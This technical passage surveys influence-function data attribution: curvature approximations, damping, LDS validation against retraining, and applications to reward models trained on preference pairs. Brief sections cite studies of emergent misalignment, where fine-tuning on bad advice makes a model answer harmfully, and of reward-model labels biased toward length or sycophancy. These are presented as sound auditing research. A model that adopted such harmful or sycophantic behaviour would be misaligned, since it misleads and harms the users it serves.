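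An individual score can be wrong even when the average LDS is good. In the two-direction example, the rule chooses λ = 0.02, where even the correct matrix gives +0.48 instead of −0.5. The indicator depends on the queries and F̂, so it cannot show that Ĥ is a poor approximation. Reporting scores at two or three values of λ would show which signs depend on λ.

### Errors that remain with an exact Hessian

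An influence score also has a first-order error from extrapolating to the removal of whole examples, and a Newton step corrects part of it. If T is the set of removed examples and Hᵢ the Hessian of example i's loss, the step estimates the parameter change as

(1/n) · (H − (1/n) Σ Hᵢ)⁻¹ Σ gᵢ,

with both sums over T. The influence estimate has the same form but leaves the removed examples' curvature in the matrix. The Newton step is exact for any quadratic loss, including the earlier example of fitting a mean to three data points.

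Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, work out how these errors grow. They analyse logistic regression with d normally distributed features, where both d and the number of removed examples k are much smaller than √n. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the errors in the parameters are:

| Comparison | Random k examples | Worst k examples |
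|---|---|---|
| Newton step and retraining | kd/n² | (k² + kd)/n² |
| Influence function and Newton step | √(kd)·(k + d)/n² | (k² + d√(kd))/n² |

When k is much smaller than d, the Newton step is far more accurate. For a single example, the gap between the two estimates is about √d times the Newton step's error.

Removing k random examples from a training set of n shifts the parameters of a model with d features by roughly √(kd)/n, so the influence function's relative extrapolation error is about (k + d)/n. With 100 features and 100,000 examples, this error is about 0.1% for one removal. A curvature matrix that is off by 20% can cause a far larger error, which more data will not reduce. So for single removals in a model like this, improving the matrix is more useful than correcting the extrapolation.

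Removing a large group makes the first-order error more important. When half the data points are removed, the influence estimate for a mean is half the true shift. In general, when k of n points are removed, the estimate is (n − k)/n times the true shift. This factor is the same for every subset of the same size, so it does not affect the LDS. Rubinstein and Hopkins propose an estimate that corrects for this factor and removes each example's own curvature from the Hessian used for that example. Like the ordinary influence estimate, theirs is a sum over examples, so it does not need a new inverse Hessian for each group. In tests on synthetic data and on movie reviews represented by fixed features from a language model, both this estimate and the Newton step were substantially more accurate than the influence function.

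These rates don't carry over directly to neural networks, which often have more parameters than training examples. For a non-convex loss, the general theorem guarantees only that a local minimum lies near the Newton step, if the loss there is sufficiently curved and smooth. Retraining may reach a different minimum.

The curvature of the query adds a separate first-order error, which a Newton step for the parameters does not remove. Heo and colleagues estimate it by adding

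(1/2n²) · u·Q·u

to the predicted change, where u is the sum of H⁻¹gᵢ over the removed examples and Q is the Hessian of the query. In the three-point example with a held-out 2, this raises the predicted increase in loss from 0.67 to 0.89, against a true increase of 1.5. Using the Newton step's shift in both terms gives exactly 1.5.

The correction raised the rank correlation with retraining by up to 0.67 in tests on groups of similar examples across six combinations of dataset and model. But u appears twice in the formula, so the correction is more sensitive than the original score to errors in the matrix. If Ĥ is half of H, the original score doubles and the correction quadruples.

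## Testing an approximation against retraining

Errors in an influence score can come from the curvature matrix, the damping, the projection or the influence formula itself, and theory rarely shows which matters most in a given network. The first test is an algebraic check of the matrix, which requires no retraining. The next steps are to retrain a small model on random subsets of its data, add data with a known effect, and compare the results with rankings that ignore curvature.

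Two studies of the common matrices appear to disagree. Hong and colleagues found that matrices closer to the Hessian generally predicted the results of retraining better, while Sindlinger and colleagues found that correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues made almost no difference.

### Checking the matrix without retraining

For a gradient v, the residual r = HĤ⁻¹v − v measures the error of the approximation Ĥ, and it is zero if Ĥ equals H. Hong and colleagues report the average of ‖r‖²/‖v‖² over a sample of training and query gradients. For a large network, H here means the damped Gauss-Newton matrix G, and Ĥ uses the same damping λ. Each gradient requires one product with H, which takes one pass over a sample of the training data, so checking a few hundred gradients takes far less computation than retraining.

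A large residual often points to a bug, such as a rotation applied backwards or a loss averaged over tokens instead of summed. A small residual is weaker evidence that the score is accurate, because errors in low-curvature directions affect the score much more than they affect the length of r. In the earlier two-direction example, where q is the query gradient, ‖r‖²/‖q‖² is 0.25% even though the score has the wrong sign.

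A more direct check is to run conjugate gradients to convergence for a few queries and compare the resulting scores with the approximate ones, by both sign and rank. This can take hundreds or thousands of matrix-vector products per query. It measures the error in the score itself, but it cannot show whether the correct score would predict the effect of retraining.

### Why removing one example mostly measures noise

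Random initial weights and batch orders make the results of retraining noisy. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate how much this noise lowers a test score. Let ν be the variance of the query between seeds, divided by its variance between training subsets. If we average R seeds per subset, then

measured correlation = noise-free correlation / √(1 + ν/R).

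The formula holds for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, and rank correlations fall in much the same way. The table applies the formula to the median noise ratios measured on three tasks. The last three columns give the fraction of the true correlation that remains.

| Model and data | ν | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
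| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| BERT, question-answering task QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The noise-to-signal ratio ν is much higher when single examples are removed. If the effects of n examples add up, the variance across random halves of the data is about n/4 times the variance across single removals. With 10,000 examples and the same training noise, a ν of 1 for random halves becomes 2,500 for single removals. With one seed, the measured correlation is 71% of the true correlation for random halves and 2% for single removals. Reaching 71% with single removals would take 2,500 seeds for each example removed.

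Experiments agree with this calculation. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports that the linear datamodelling score (LDS) drops sharply when each subset leaves out only one example. On the concrete-strength network, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing different single examples gave noisy, nearly identical output distributions, so predictions had almost no correlation with the outputs of individual retrained models. A clear correlation appeared when they averaged the outputs for each removal over a very large number of seeds.

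Using the same random choices for both models in a comparison removes some of the noise. Li and colleagues did this with GPT-2 small and 1,024 text sequences. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models that each left out one, with the same initial weights and batches, for a total of 2,550 training runs. They chose the 50 sequences at random before computing any scores, so the test was not limited to the highest-scoring sequences.

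### Computing the LDS

Because of this noise, most recent studies use the LDS, usually retraining on random halves of the training set with several seeds per subset. They compute the rank correlation for each query and report the average.

The number of retrainings varies widely. Hong and colleagues retrained each network they studied 5,000 times, using 50 seeds for each of 100 subsets. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) used 3 seeds for each of 64 subsets, or 192 retrainings. Training on half the data for the same number of epochs takes about half the computation, so 192 such retrainings take about as much computation as 96 full training runs.

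Vary and colleagues reduce the number of runs by correcting for the noise instead of averaging over more seeds. They estimate the noise variance from as few as two seeds per subset, subtract it from the variance of the averaged results, and recompute the correlation. On the three tasks in the table, this reproduced a five-seed LDS as accurately as averaging did, with two to five times fewer retrainings.

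They also correct for having few subsets. On average, the sample rank correlation is slightly too close to zero. For normally distributed data with a true rank correlation of 0.5, the average is about 0.46 with ten subsets and 0.495 with a hundred. If ρ is the sample rank correlation over M subsets and τ is Kendall's tau, which counts how many pairs of subsets the predictions put in the right order, then

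((M + 1)ρ − 3τ)/(M − 2)

has no such bias. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as 96 without it. Averaging over many queries does not remove the bias, because it has the same direction for each query.

The LDS tests only predictions made by adding up scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that different patterns of results can lead to the same individual scores. Suppose a model learns a behaviour only if its training data include at least one of A and B and at least one of C and D. Four of the six possible pairs teach the behaviour (AC, AD, BC and BD), but AB and CD do not. All four examples are equally useful on average, so the best additive scores are equal and cannot distinguish the pairs that teach the behaviour from those that don't.

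Retraining also restricts the test to small models. The *dattri-LLM* library (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) can run several attribution methods on a model with 110 billion parameters using four GPUs, but retraining such a model hundreds of times is infeasible. Researchers usually test on a smaller model of the same type and assume that the result also holds for the larger one.

### Planting data with a known effect

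Planted data can test whether influence scores find a known cause. A tester adds a small set of examples that teach something found nowhere else in the training data, such as a made-up word with a fixed meaning, then trains one model with these examples and another without them. The tester keeps the queries that only the first model answers correctly, ranks the training data by influence score for each query, and counts how many of the top ten examples are planted.

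This test takes only two training runs per planted property, one with the planted examples and one without, but a single pair cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the random seed. The run without the planted examples is essential because an example's content does not establish its effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) shows this for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of harmful data makes a model give harmful answers in unrelated contexts.

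In an experiment by Paulo and colleagues, half of the fine-tuning examples gave bad advice and half gave good advice. WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, while EK-FAC influence scores reached 0.917. But when the researchers filtered the data by each score and retrained, filtering by EK-FAC changed the rate of harmful answers at least as much as filtering by WildGuard. A test that only measured how well each method identified the bad examples would have ranked WildGuard higher.

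### Comparing with rankings that ignore curvature

The simplest baseline is the inner product of gradients, which takes almost no extra work. Very heavy damping gives nearly the same ranking as this baseline, so if the largest damping λ in a sweep gives the best LDS, the curvature matrix is probably adding little. The baseline and the Hessian approximation need the same projection, layers and normalisation, since a difference in any of these could hide the effect of the matrix.

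BM25, a standard formula for text search, is a baseline that uses no gradients. It scores a document by the words it shares with the query, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for length. If BM25 finds the planted examples equally well, the test provides no evidence that influence scores detect more than shared vocabulary. Retraining can still show that influence scores work better than shared vocabulary, as it did in the grammar experiments of Dai and colleagues.

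### Matrix error and LDS in small networks

Hong and colleagues provide the most detailed test of whether a better matrix gives better scores. They trained fully connected networks on 90% of a set of 1,797 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels. The networks were small enough for them to compute the full Hessian, and used tanh activations, which curve everywhere, so the residual term R was not automatically zero. For each combination of training length, depth and width, they retrained 5,000 models to compute an LDS.

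The matrices that approximated the Hessian better generally had a higher LDS:

Hessian ≳ G > G without the blocks between layers > EK-FAC > K-FAC.

To find out how much accuracy each approximation loses, Hong and colleagues moved from the Hessian to K-FAC one step at a time. Each cell of the table gives a step's percentage of the total increase in matrix error, then its percentage of the total loss in LDS. All the networks are 16 units wide.

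| Depth and epochs | Hessian to G | Drop blocks between layers | Blocks to EK-FAC | EK-FAC to K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10 epochs | 3.5 / 71.6 | 6.7 / 13.1 | 29.6 / −2.3 | 60.2 / 17.6 |
| 8, 100 epochs | 2.6 / 19.4 | 12.6 / 26.3 | 26.8 / 30.4 | 58.1 / 24.0 |
| 8, 1,000 epochs | 0.04 / 5.2 | 8.3 / 47.0 | 50.7 / 8.7 | 41.0 / 39.2 |
| 1, 100 epochs | 0.1 / 11.7 | 6.6 / 8.8 | 28.5 / 33.8 | 64.8 / 45.6 |
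| 4, 100 epochs | 0.2 / 39.7 | 9.2 / 25.0 | 38.6 / 11.7 | 52.0 / 23.6 |

The paper describes the 71.6 as a drop in percentage points, but the LDS figures for each network sum to 100, so they are shares of the total change. A large share can therefore be a small loss. For example, dropping the blocks between layers accounts for 47% of the LDS loss after 1,000 epochs, when all the methods have similar scores. The negative share means that after 10 epochs EK-FAC had a slightly higher LDS than the exact blocks it approximates, so the ordering has at least one exception.

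In the network trained for 10 epochs, replacing H with G contributed 3.5% of the matrix error but 72% of the LDS loss. After 1,000 epochs, it contributed 5% of the LDS loss. This drop fits the theory, because R contains the output errors, which shrink during training. Hong and colleagues also measured R directly and found that it made up a smaller part of the Hessian as training progressed and a larger part in deeper networks.

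For an unconverged model, G can be a poor matrix for predicting the effect of retraining even if it is the right one for the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), whose own Hessian is G + λI. The PBRF describes an edit to the trained model, while the LDS measures the effect of training again for the same 10 epochs.

The length of r understates errors in low-curvature directions, so the shares of matrix error in the table are a poor guide to which approximation to improve. In their abstract, Hong and colleagues attribute most of both the error and the LDS loss to K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues. In the table, moving from EK-FAC to K-FAC causes most of the error in four of the five networks, but no more than 46% of the LDS loss in any network.

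The blocks between layers matter more in deeper networks. Dropping them caused 9% of the loss in LDS at depth 1 and about 25% at depths 4 and 8, and they also held a larger part of G in deeper networks. This weakens the argument that these blocks are negligible when there are many output classes, although the test had only ten digit classes. The percentages are also unstable. At depth 1, widening the network from 16 to 32 units raised the share caused by dropping these blocks from 9% to 47%, which could easily happen if the total loss in LDS is small and noisy.

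The inversion method may also have affected the results. Instead of damping, Hong and colleagues used a pseudo-inverse that drops every eigenvalue with magnitude below 10⁻⁴ and inverts the rest. It multiplies the gradient's component along an eigenvector by about 9,100 if the eigenvalue is 0.00011, but by zero if it is 0.00009. Two nearly identical matrices can therefore give very different scores if an eigenvalue falls just above the cutoff in one and just below it in the other. Hong and colleagues did not test other cutoffs. They acknowledge wide confidence intervals for deep networks and short training, which is where the 72% comes from.

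Damping would probably have brought the methods closer together, because it limits the effect of small eigenvalues. The experiment shows that the choice of matrix can affect how well scores predict retraining, but it may overstate the difference for damped scores. It also included no transformers or convolutional networks.

### Grammar and facts in GPT-2-type models

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores can identify the training sentences from which a language model learned a grammatical or factual property. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on a corpus without the sentences containing that property. The models used GPT-2 architectures with up to 356 million parameters and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers then checked whether the scores identified the removed sentences for queries that the full model got right and the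 filtered model got wrong.

Each query is a pair of sentences that differ only in the property, such as "The boy hurt himself" and the ungrammatical "The boy hurt herself". The researchers subtract a training sentence's influence on the incorrect version from its influence on the correct one, which removes much of what the two versions share. They compared three methods:

- plain gradient similarity, with the identity as the matrix;
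- TrackStar, with an empirical Fisher estimated from projected gradients;
- K-FAC, with labels sampled from the model.

The table gives the results for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The last three columns show the percentage of the top ten training sentences that contained the property. Negative polarity items are words such as "anymore", which need a negation or a similar context.

| Property | Accuracy, full / filtered | Queries | Plain gradients | TrackStar | K-FAC |
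|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1 / 91.3 | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0 / 54.0 | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7 / 44.5 | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 75.0 / 49.9 | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

K-FAC did best on all four. On word order in questions, plain gradients had more than twice the precision of TrackStar, although the paper describes plain gradients as consistently the weakest method. An empirical Fisher like TrackStar's can therefore do worse than no curvature matrix, though TrackStar also changes the matrix to reduce the weight of directions common in the queries.

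BM25 found sentences with the right reflexives 100% of the time. This is weak evidence about influence functions, because the researchers had identified those sentences by their reflexives, and the two versions of each query differ only in the reflexive. BM25 matched the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse on the other two properties.

For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, TrackStar did best and K-FAC came close, but precision never exceeded 35% on the main corpus or 26% on Wikipedia. The queries are doubtful because, on the main corpus, the full model recalled 52 facts that the filtered model missed, but the reverse was true of another 30. Removing competing answers can explain some of the 30 reversals, but the comparison used one seed per model, so many of the 52 could also be due to chance.

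Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. For a query about "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could provide indirect evidence. For facts on Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. The precision figures therefore underestimate how often the top-ranked sentences were useful, by an unknown amount.

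Sindlinger and colleagues used K-FAC for the main experiments because, in their experience, the eigenvalue correction did not clearly improve attribution. In a smaller comparison with 500,000 sentences per property, EK-FAC, which includes the correction, had an average precision of 55.4% at one damping level and 56.1% at another, compared with 55.0% and 55.9% for K-FAC with the same projection. The two methods' scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.97. Combining K-FAC with the projection in a simpler way lowered average precision by about 2 points, so the way they compressed the gradients affected precision more than the correction did.

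### What could reconcile the two studies

The two studies disagree only about the eigenvalue correction, which accounted for 18% to 46% of the LDS loss in the digit networks but changed precision by less than half a point in the language model. Sindlinger and colleagues also found that K-FAC improved on plain gradients, but this does not conflict with the results of Hong and colleagues, who did not test that baseline.

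Heavier damping is one possible reason. The K-FAC experiments used a λ of one tenth of the mean eigenvalue. Suppose the mean is 1 and an eigenvalue is 0.002 under K-FAC and 0.01 under EK-FAC. Without damping, the multipliers are 500 and 100. With λ = 0.1, they are 9.8 and 9.1, so the correction makes little difference. But damping cannot be the whole explanation, because the correction gained only 0.4 points when λ was ten times smaller.

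The language-model study also scaled every gradient to the same length after multiplying it by the inverse square root of the curvature matrix. Its scores are therefore cosines, which omit how strongly a training example affects the model. The scaling prevents a few very large gradients from dominating the ranking, but the scores no longer estimate the effect of removing an example. The scaling also favours very short texts. Of the Wikipedia sentences ranked highest for facts, 22% had no finite verb (for example, "Buenos Aires, October 23"), which the researchers attribute to the scaling.

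The gradients were all projected to 64 × 64 numbers per weight matrix, which could blur small differences between EK-FAC and K-FAC. Model size and architecture could also matter, but they are unlikely to explain everything, because ASTRA, which solves for the Gauss-Newton answer more accurately than EK-FAC, usually had a higher LDS in tests that included GPT-2.

The choice of target seems more important. Precision in the top ten depends only on whether the ten highest-scoring sentences contain the property, while the LDS uses the score of every training example. In another comparison, Sindlinger and colleagues compressed the query gradients to rank 32. Among sentences with the property, the resulting scores had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from other versions of K-FAC and EK-FAC, but precision stayed within 6 points of the best version for every property. Because precision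 changed so little between such different rankings, it is a poor way to detect a small improvement in the matrix.

A crude approximation can still do well on a retraining test that compares only the most and least influential examples. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to the test questions harmful. Removing the most influential 20% of the examples lowered this to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. They trained 12 models for each filtered dataset. Across three datasets, EK-FAC was only slightly better than plain gradient similarity at separating these two groups.

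The evidence is consistent with a better matrix helping more when every score has to be accurate than when we only need the top of a ranking. Computing the LDS and retrieval precision for the same matrices on the same language model would test this directly.

### Interpreting a low score

A low LDS can have causes other than a bad curvature matrix. With one seed per subset on CIFAR-10, training noise would reduce a true correlation of 0.6 to about 0.29. The influence scores also depend on which trained model supplies the gradients, so averaging them over several models can raise the LDS without changing the curvature method. Vary and colleagues could usually predict the gain for larger groups of models from just two.

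*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* notes that a single extreme score can also make the LDS unreliable. Suppose 1,000 training examples have scores with a standard deviation of 1, and one more has a score of 1,000. Without the extreme example, the sums for random halves would have a standard deviation of about 16, but including it changes a sum by 1,000. The predicted order of the subsets then depends mostly on whether they contain that example. A near-zero eigenvalue could cause such a score, but so could an unusual gradient, even with the correct matrix.

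Very low scores are also hard to compare. When *dattri* repeated LDS tests with different training seeds and subsets, the error bars were small except for methods with an LDS near zero. A low score may also result from poorly chosen damping, non-additive effects of training examples, or retraining that leads to a different minimum.

To test whether the matrix is responsible for a low linear datamodeling score (LDS), one can change only the matrix and keep the trained models, gradients and subsets fixed, choosing the damping λ separately for each matrix on validation queries. The most informative comparison is with the damped Gauss-Newton equations solved to convergence. If the converged solution clearly raises the LDS, the approximation was lowering the score. If it does not, a more accurate approximation of the Gauss-Newton matrix is unlikely to help, although approximating a different matrix,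 such as the full Hessian early in training, still might.

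## Reward models trained on preference pairs

A reward model gives each response a score, and developers then train a language model to write responses that score highly. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label recording which one a person preferred. The usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking players from the results of their matches. If r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected responses, the margin is

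m = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

The model assigns probability p = σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) to the recorded preference, and the loss on the pair is −log p.

The network affects this loss only through the margin, which is a single number. For each pair, the Gauss-Newton matrix G and the empirical Fisher therefore differ only by a scalar factor that depends on p. This factor is most extreme when the model confidently disagrees with a label, which often happens when the label is wrong.

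### The curvature of one pair

The derivative of log σ(m) is 1 − σ(m), so the gradient of the loss on a pair is

g = −(1 − p)∇m.

As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, the weight 1 − p vanishes as the model becomes confident in the recorded preference. Differentiating once more gives the pair's Hessian,

p(1 − p)∇m∇mᵀ − (1 − p)∇²m.

The first term is the pair's contribution to G, and the second is its contribution to the residual term R. The empirical Fisher uses ggᵀ, which equals (1 − p)²∇m∇mᵀ.

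If only a linear last layer is trained on frozen features, ∇²m is zero and G equals the Hessian. The model is then a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features, and *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) gives the matrix for this case. The formulas for a nonlinear reward model and the numerical examples below are calculated from the definitions rather than taken from published work.

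The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the predicted outcome. It peaks at p = ½, where, according to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a label gives the most information about the difference in reward. Shen and colleagues used the last-layer matrix to choose which pairs to send to labellers. In tests with two datasets and three language models, two classical experimental-design methods performed best among eight selection rules. This supports using the matrix to measure how much the model would learn from a pair, but the tests did not include attribution.

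Swapping the label turns p into 1 − p, which leaves p(1 − p) unchanged. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) makes the same observation about the classical model, whose Hessian does not depend on who won. In a deep reward model, only R depends on the label. R's weight is 1/p times G's, so the two are nearly equal at p = 0.95, but R's is 20 times as large at p = 0.05. Dropping R therefore discards the most curvature on the pairs that the model gets wrong. The R terms average to zero if the labels are distributed as the model predicts.

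Chatbot rankings show how well the formula works in the linear case. On Chatbot Arena, users vote between the answers of two chatbots, and a Bradley-Terry model with one weight per chatbot turns the votes into scores. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) used a first-order influence estimate to find the votes that did most to keep one chatbot ahead of another. They then removed those votes and refitted the scores exactly. Removing 0.003% of the votes changed which chatbot ranked first. The refit confirms every reversal they report, but it cannot find reversals that the estimate missed.

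### Calibrated models

Sampling labels from the model gives G on average, as for any classifier. Sampling a label for a preference pair means swapping the two responses with probability 1 − p before computing the gradient. The empirical Fisher also equals G on average if the model is calibrated, meaning that labellers choose the higher-scoring response as often as the model predicts. Suppose the model gives that response a probability of 0.8, and labellers choose it 80% of the time. The empirical Fisher's weight is 0.04 for the pairs where they choose it and 0.64 for the rest. The average is 0.16, which equals the weight in G, 0.8 × 0.2.

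Calibration over the whole dataset is not enough to make the empirical Fisher match G, however. Suppose the model gives its favoured response a probability of 80% in every pair. In half the pairs, which differ mainly in length, labellers always choose that response, while in the other half they choose it 60% of the time. The model is then calibrated overall, but the empirical weight is 0.04 in the first half and 0.28 in the second, while G has a weight of 0.16 in both. The empirical Fisher would therefore make influence scores in the length direction four times too large and the others too small.

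The model also has to be calibrated on its own training pairs, which is unlikely after several epochs of training.

### Mislabelled pairs

For a single pair, the ratio of the empirical Fisher's weight to G's is (1 − p)/p. The table gives the weights for three pairs. Its last two columns give the size of an undamped score when the query gradient is ∇m, ∇m has length 1, and all pairs that vary in this direction have the same p.

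| Pair | p | Weight in g | Weight in G | Weight in empirical Fisher | Score with G | Score with empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the label | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 1.05 | 20 |
| Model is undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Model disagrees with the label | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.9025 | 20 | 1.05 |

The empirical Fisher understates the curvature 19-fold at p = 0.95 and overstates it 19-fold at p = 0.05, which is typical of a flipped label. This reverses the ranking and shrinks the scores of pairs with flipped labels, which are usually the pairs someone auditing a preference dataset is looking for.

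Random labelling errors do less damage than this suggests. If 5% of the labels in every direction are flipped and the model gives those pairs a p of 0.05 and the others 0.95, the average empirical weight is 0.0475, the same as in G. The model is calibrated in this case, because it assigns a probability of 5% to the flipped labels and they occur 5% of the time.

The problem arises when the flipped labels cluster. If they make up 30% of the pairs in one direction, the empirical Fisher's curvature there is 0.27, and scores are 5.7 times too small. In a direction with no flipped labels, the curvature is 0.0025 and scores are 19 times too large. The score of a flipped pair in the cluster is therefore too small by a factor of about 109 relative to that of a clean pair elsewhere. This can happen even after training to a minimum, because the gradients of the flipped pairs can cancel. Errors are likely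 to cluster when they come from a labeller's habit or a misunderstood guideline, and such errors are especially important to find in an audit.

For this loss, multiplying each stored gradient by √(p/(1 − p)) before taking outer products turns the empirical Fisher into G exactly. The only extra input is the margin, which the forward pass already computes. The unscaled loss gradients are still the right ones for g. This scaling doesn't work for a language model's loss, because that loss depends on many outputs. If p is very close to 1, the gradient of the loss may be too small to store accurately, so it is safer to store the gradient of the margin.

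### How damping hides the difference

After several epochs, a reward model may be confident about nearly every pair that varies in some direction. If all of these pairs have p = 0.99 and the squared component of ∇m along that direction averages 1, the curvature along it is 0.0099 under G and 0.0001 under the empirical Fisher.

| Damping λ | G + λ | Empirical Fisher + λ | Ratio | Share of G + λ due to λ |
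|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 99 | 0% |
| 0.001 | 0.0109 | 0.0011 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0199 | 0.0101 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.1099 | 0.1001 | 1.1 | 91% |

Damping reduces the gap from 99-fold to about 10-fold at λ = 0.001, and to 1.1-fold at λ = 0.1. At the larger value, damping makes up 91% of the larger denominator, so the two matrices give similar scores only because neither has much effect.

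### Queries about a single reward

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves every margin unchanged. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) shows that adding any function C(x) of the prompt to the reward r(x, y) also leaves the loss on every pair unchanged. Preference data therefore determine only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) notes that this invariance is why the classical model's Fisher matrix is not positive definite.

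Statisticians remove the freedom by adding a constraint, such as fixing one score at zero. According to the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), this works only if a chain of comparisons connects every pair of items. Reward data usually lack such chains between prompts, because labellers compare responses to the same prompt. A neural network's rewards still seem comparable across prompts, but because of its shared features and initial weights rather than comparisons between prompts.

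The choice of constraint also affects how precisely the data seem to determine a single score. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) proves that requiring the scores to sum to zero minimises the sum of their variances. Influence on a single score depends on the constraint too. If chatbot A's score is fixed at zero, a vote's influence on chatbot B's score is its influence on the difference between B's score and A's. A vote's influence on the difference between two scores is the same under any of these constraints.

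In a reward model, damping often takes the place of the constraint. Suppose the reward has two features. The first is ½ for one response in each pair and −½ for the other. The second is close to 1 for every response and differs by 0.1 within a pair. If p = ½ for every pair and both differences are equally likely to have either sign, then G = diag(0.25, 0.0025). Consider a training pair with ∇m = (1, −0.1), so g = (−0.5, 0.05). The table gives its score for two queries: the difference in reward between two responses that share the second feature, with q = (1, 0), and the reward of a single response, with q = (0.5, 1).

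| Damping λ | Difference of rewards | Single reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | +19 |
| 0.01 | −1.9 | +3.0 |
| 0.1 | −1.4 | −0.2 |

The score for the difference falls by less than a third over this range. The score for the single reward changes sign, because the second feature makes up most of that reward and the pairs barely constrain that feature's weight. The answer to a query such as "why does this response get a reward of 7?" therefore depends heavily on λ. It is safer to ask why the response gets a higher reward than another response to the same prompt.

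The preference loss has zero curvature along any parameter direction that changes the two rewards in each pair equally, such as one that adds a constant to every reward. In theory, such a direction adds nothing to the influence score, because the training gradient has no component along it. But the damped inverse multiplies the query gradient's component along it by 1/λ, so any approximation that mixes this direction with others can produce a large error.

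K-FAC makes a different error if it treats the two responses as separate positions in a sequence. The "expand" variant then omits the cross terms between the responses, which make the shared part of the reward cancel. In the example, it gives diag(0.125, 0.50) instead of diag(0.25, 0.0025), so the second direction looks 200 times as curved as it is, and the undamped score for the single reward becomes −1.9 instead of +19. The "reduce" variant sums the output gradients, which are equal and opposite for the two responses, so its estimate of the last layer's curvature is zero. EK-FAC avoids both errors in this example if it estimates its eigenvalues from the gradient of the whole pair.

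Some training methods do constrain individual rewards. *Helping or Herding?* adds a penalty of η(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², where η is a small positive constant, because reward models with different C(x) cannot otherwise be combined meaningfully. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) centres rewards around zero to stop the heads of an ensemble drifting apart. The first penalty has a curvature of 8η with respect to a constant added to every reward. An influence calculation should include such a penalty in both the gradients and the curvature matrix. The influence score for a single reward is then well defined, but it partly reflects the penalty rather than the labellers' choices.

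### Detecting biased labels with DataInf

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether influence scores can find biased labels. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a reward model with LoRA, which left about 42 million trainable parameters, on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences for helpful responses. In one experiment they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response, and in another they flipped 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic one. The query was the loss on validation pairs without the bias. The length experiment used 2,629 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter response, and the sycophancy experiment used 171 in which people had preferred the less sycophantic one.

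They computed the scores with DataInf, which averages simple inverses built from each pair's loss gradient. To save storage, they compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes by shuffling its entries, giving them random signs and summing them in groups. For 100,000 pairs, compression took 11.1 hours and computing the scores took another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for ordinary DataInf. Detection was about equally accurate with and without compression.

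Influence scores detected flipped labels with an area under the detection curve (AUROC) of 0.800 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, where 0.5 is chance. The best of four other scoring methods, the reward model's confidence in the label, reached 0.616 and 0.585. At equal false-positive rates, influence scores found more flipped labels than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro did when asked to compare the responses.

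To find 80% of the 984 labels flipped for length, an auditor would still have to accept a false-positive rate of about 34%. That means inspecting about 5,500 of the 15,000 pairs, and fewer than 800 of those inspected would have flipped labels.

The choice of validation pairs determines what the scores detect. When Min and colleagues used validation pairs in which people had preferred the longer response, the AUROC fell from 0.800 to 0.202, close to the 0.200 that exactly reversing the ranking would give. Validation pairs from a different dataset gave 0.620. For comparison with the length result, a rule that uses only the text and flags every pair in which the preferred response is longer would catch all the flipped labels and give an AUROC of about 0.64. This estimate is based on how many labels the researchers had to flip in the fifth of the data they altered. Influence scores do clearly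 better than this rule, but the rule does better than all four of the other scoring methods.

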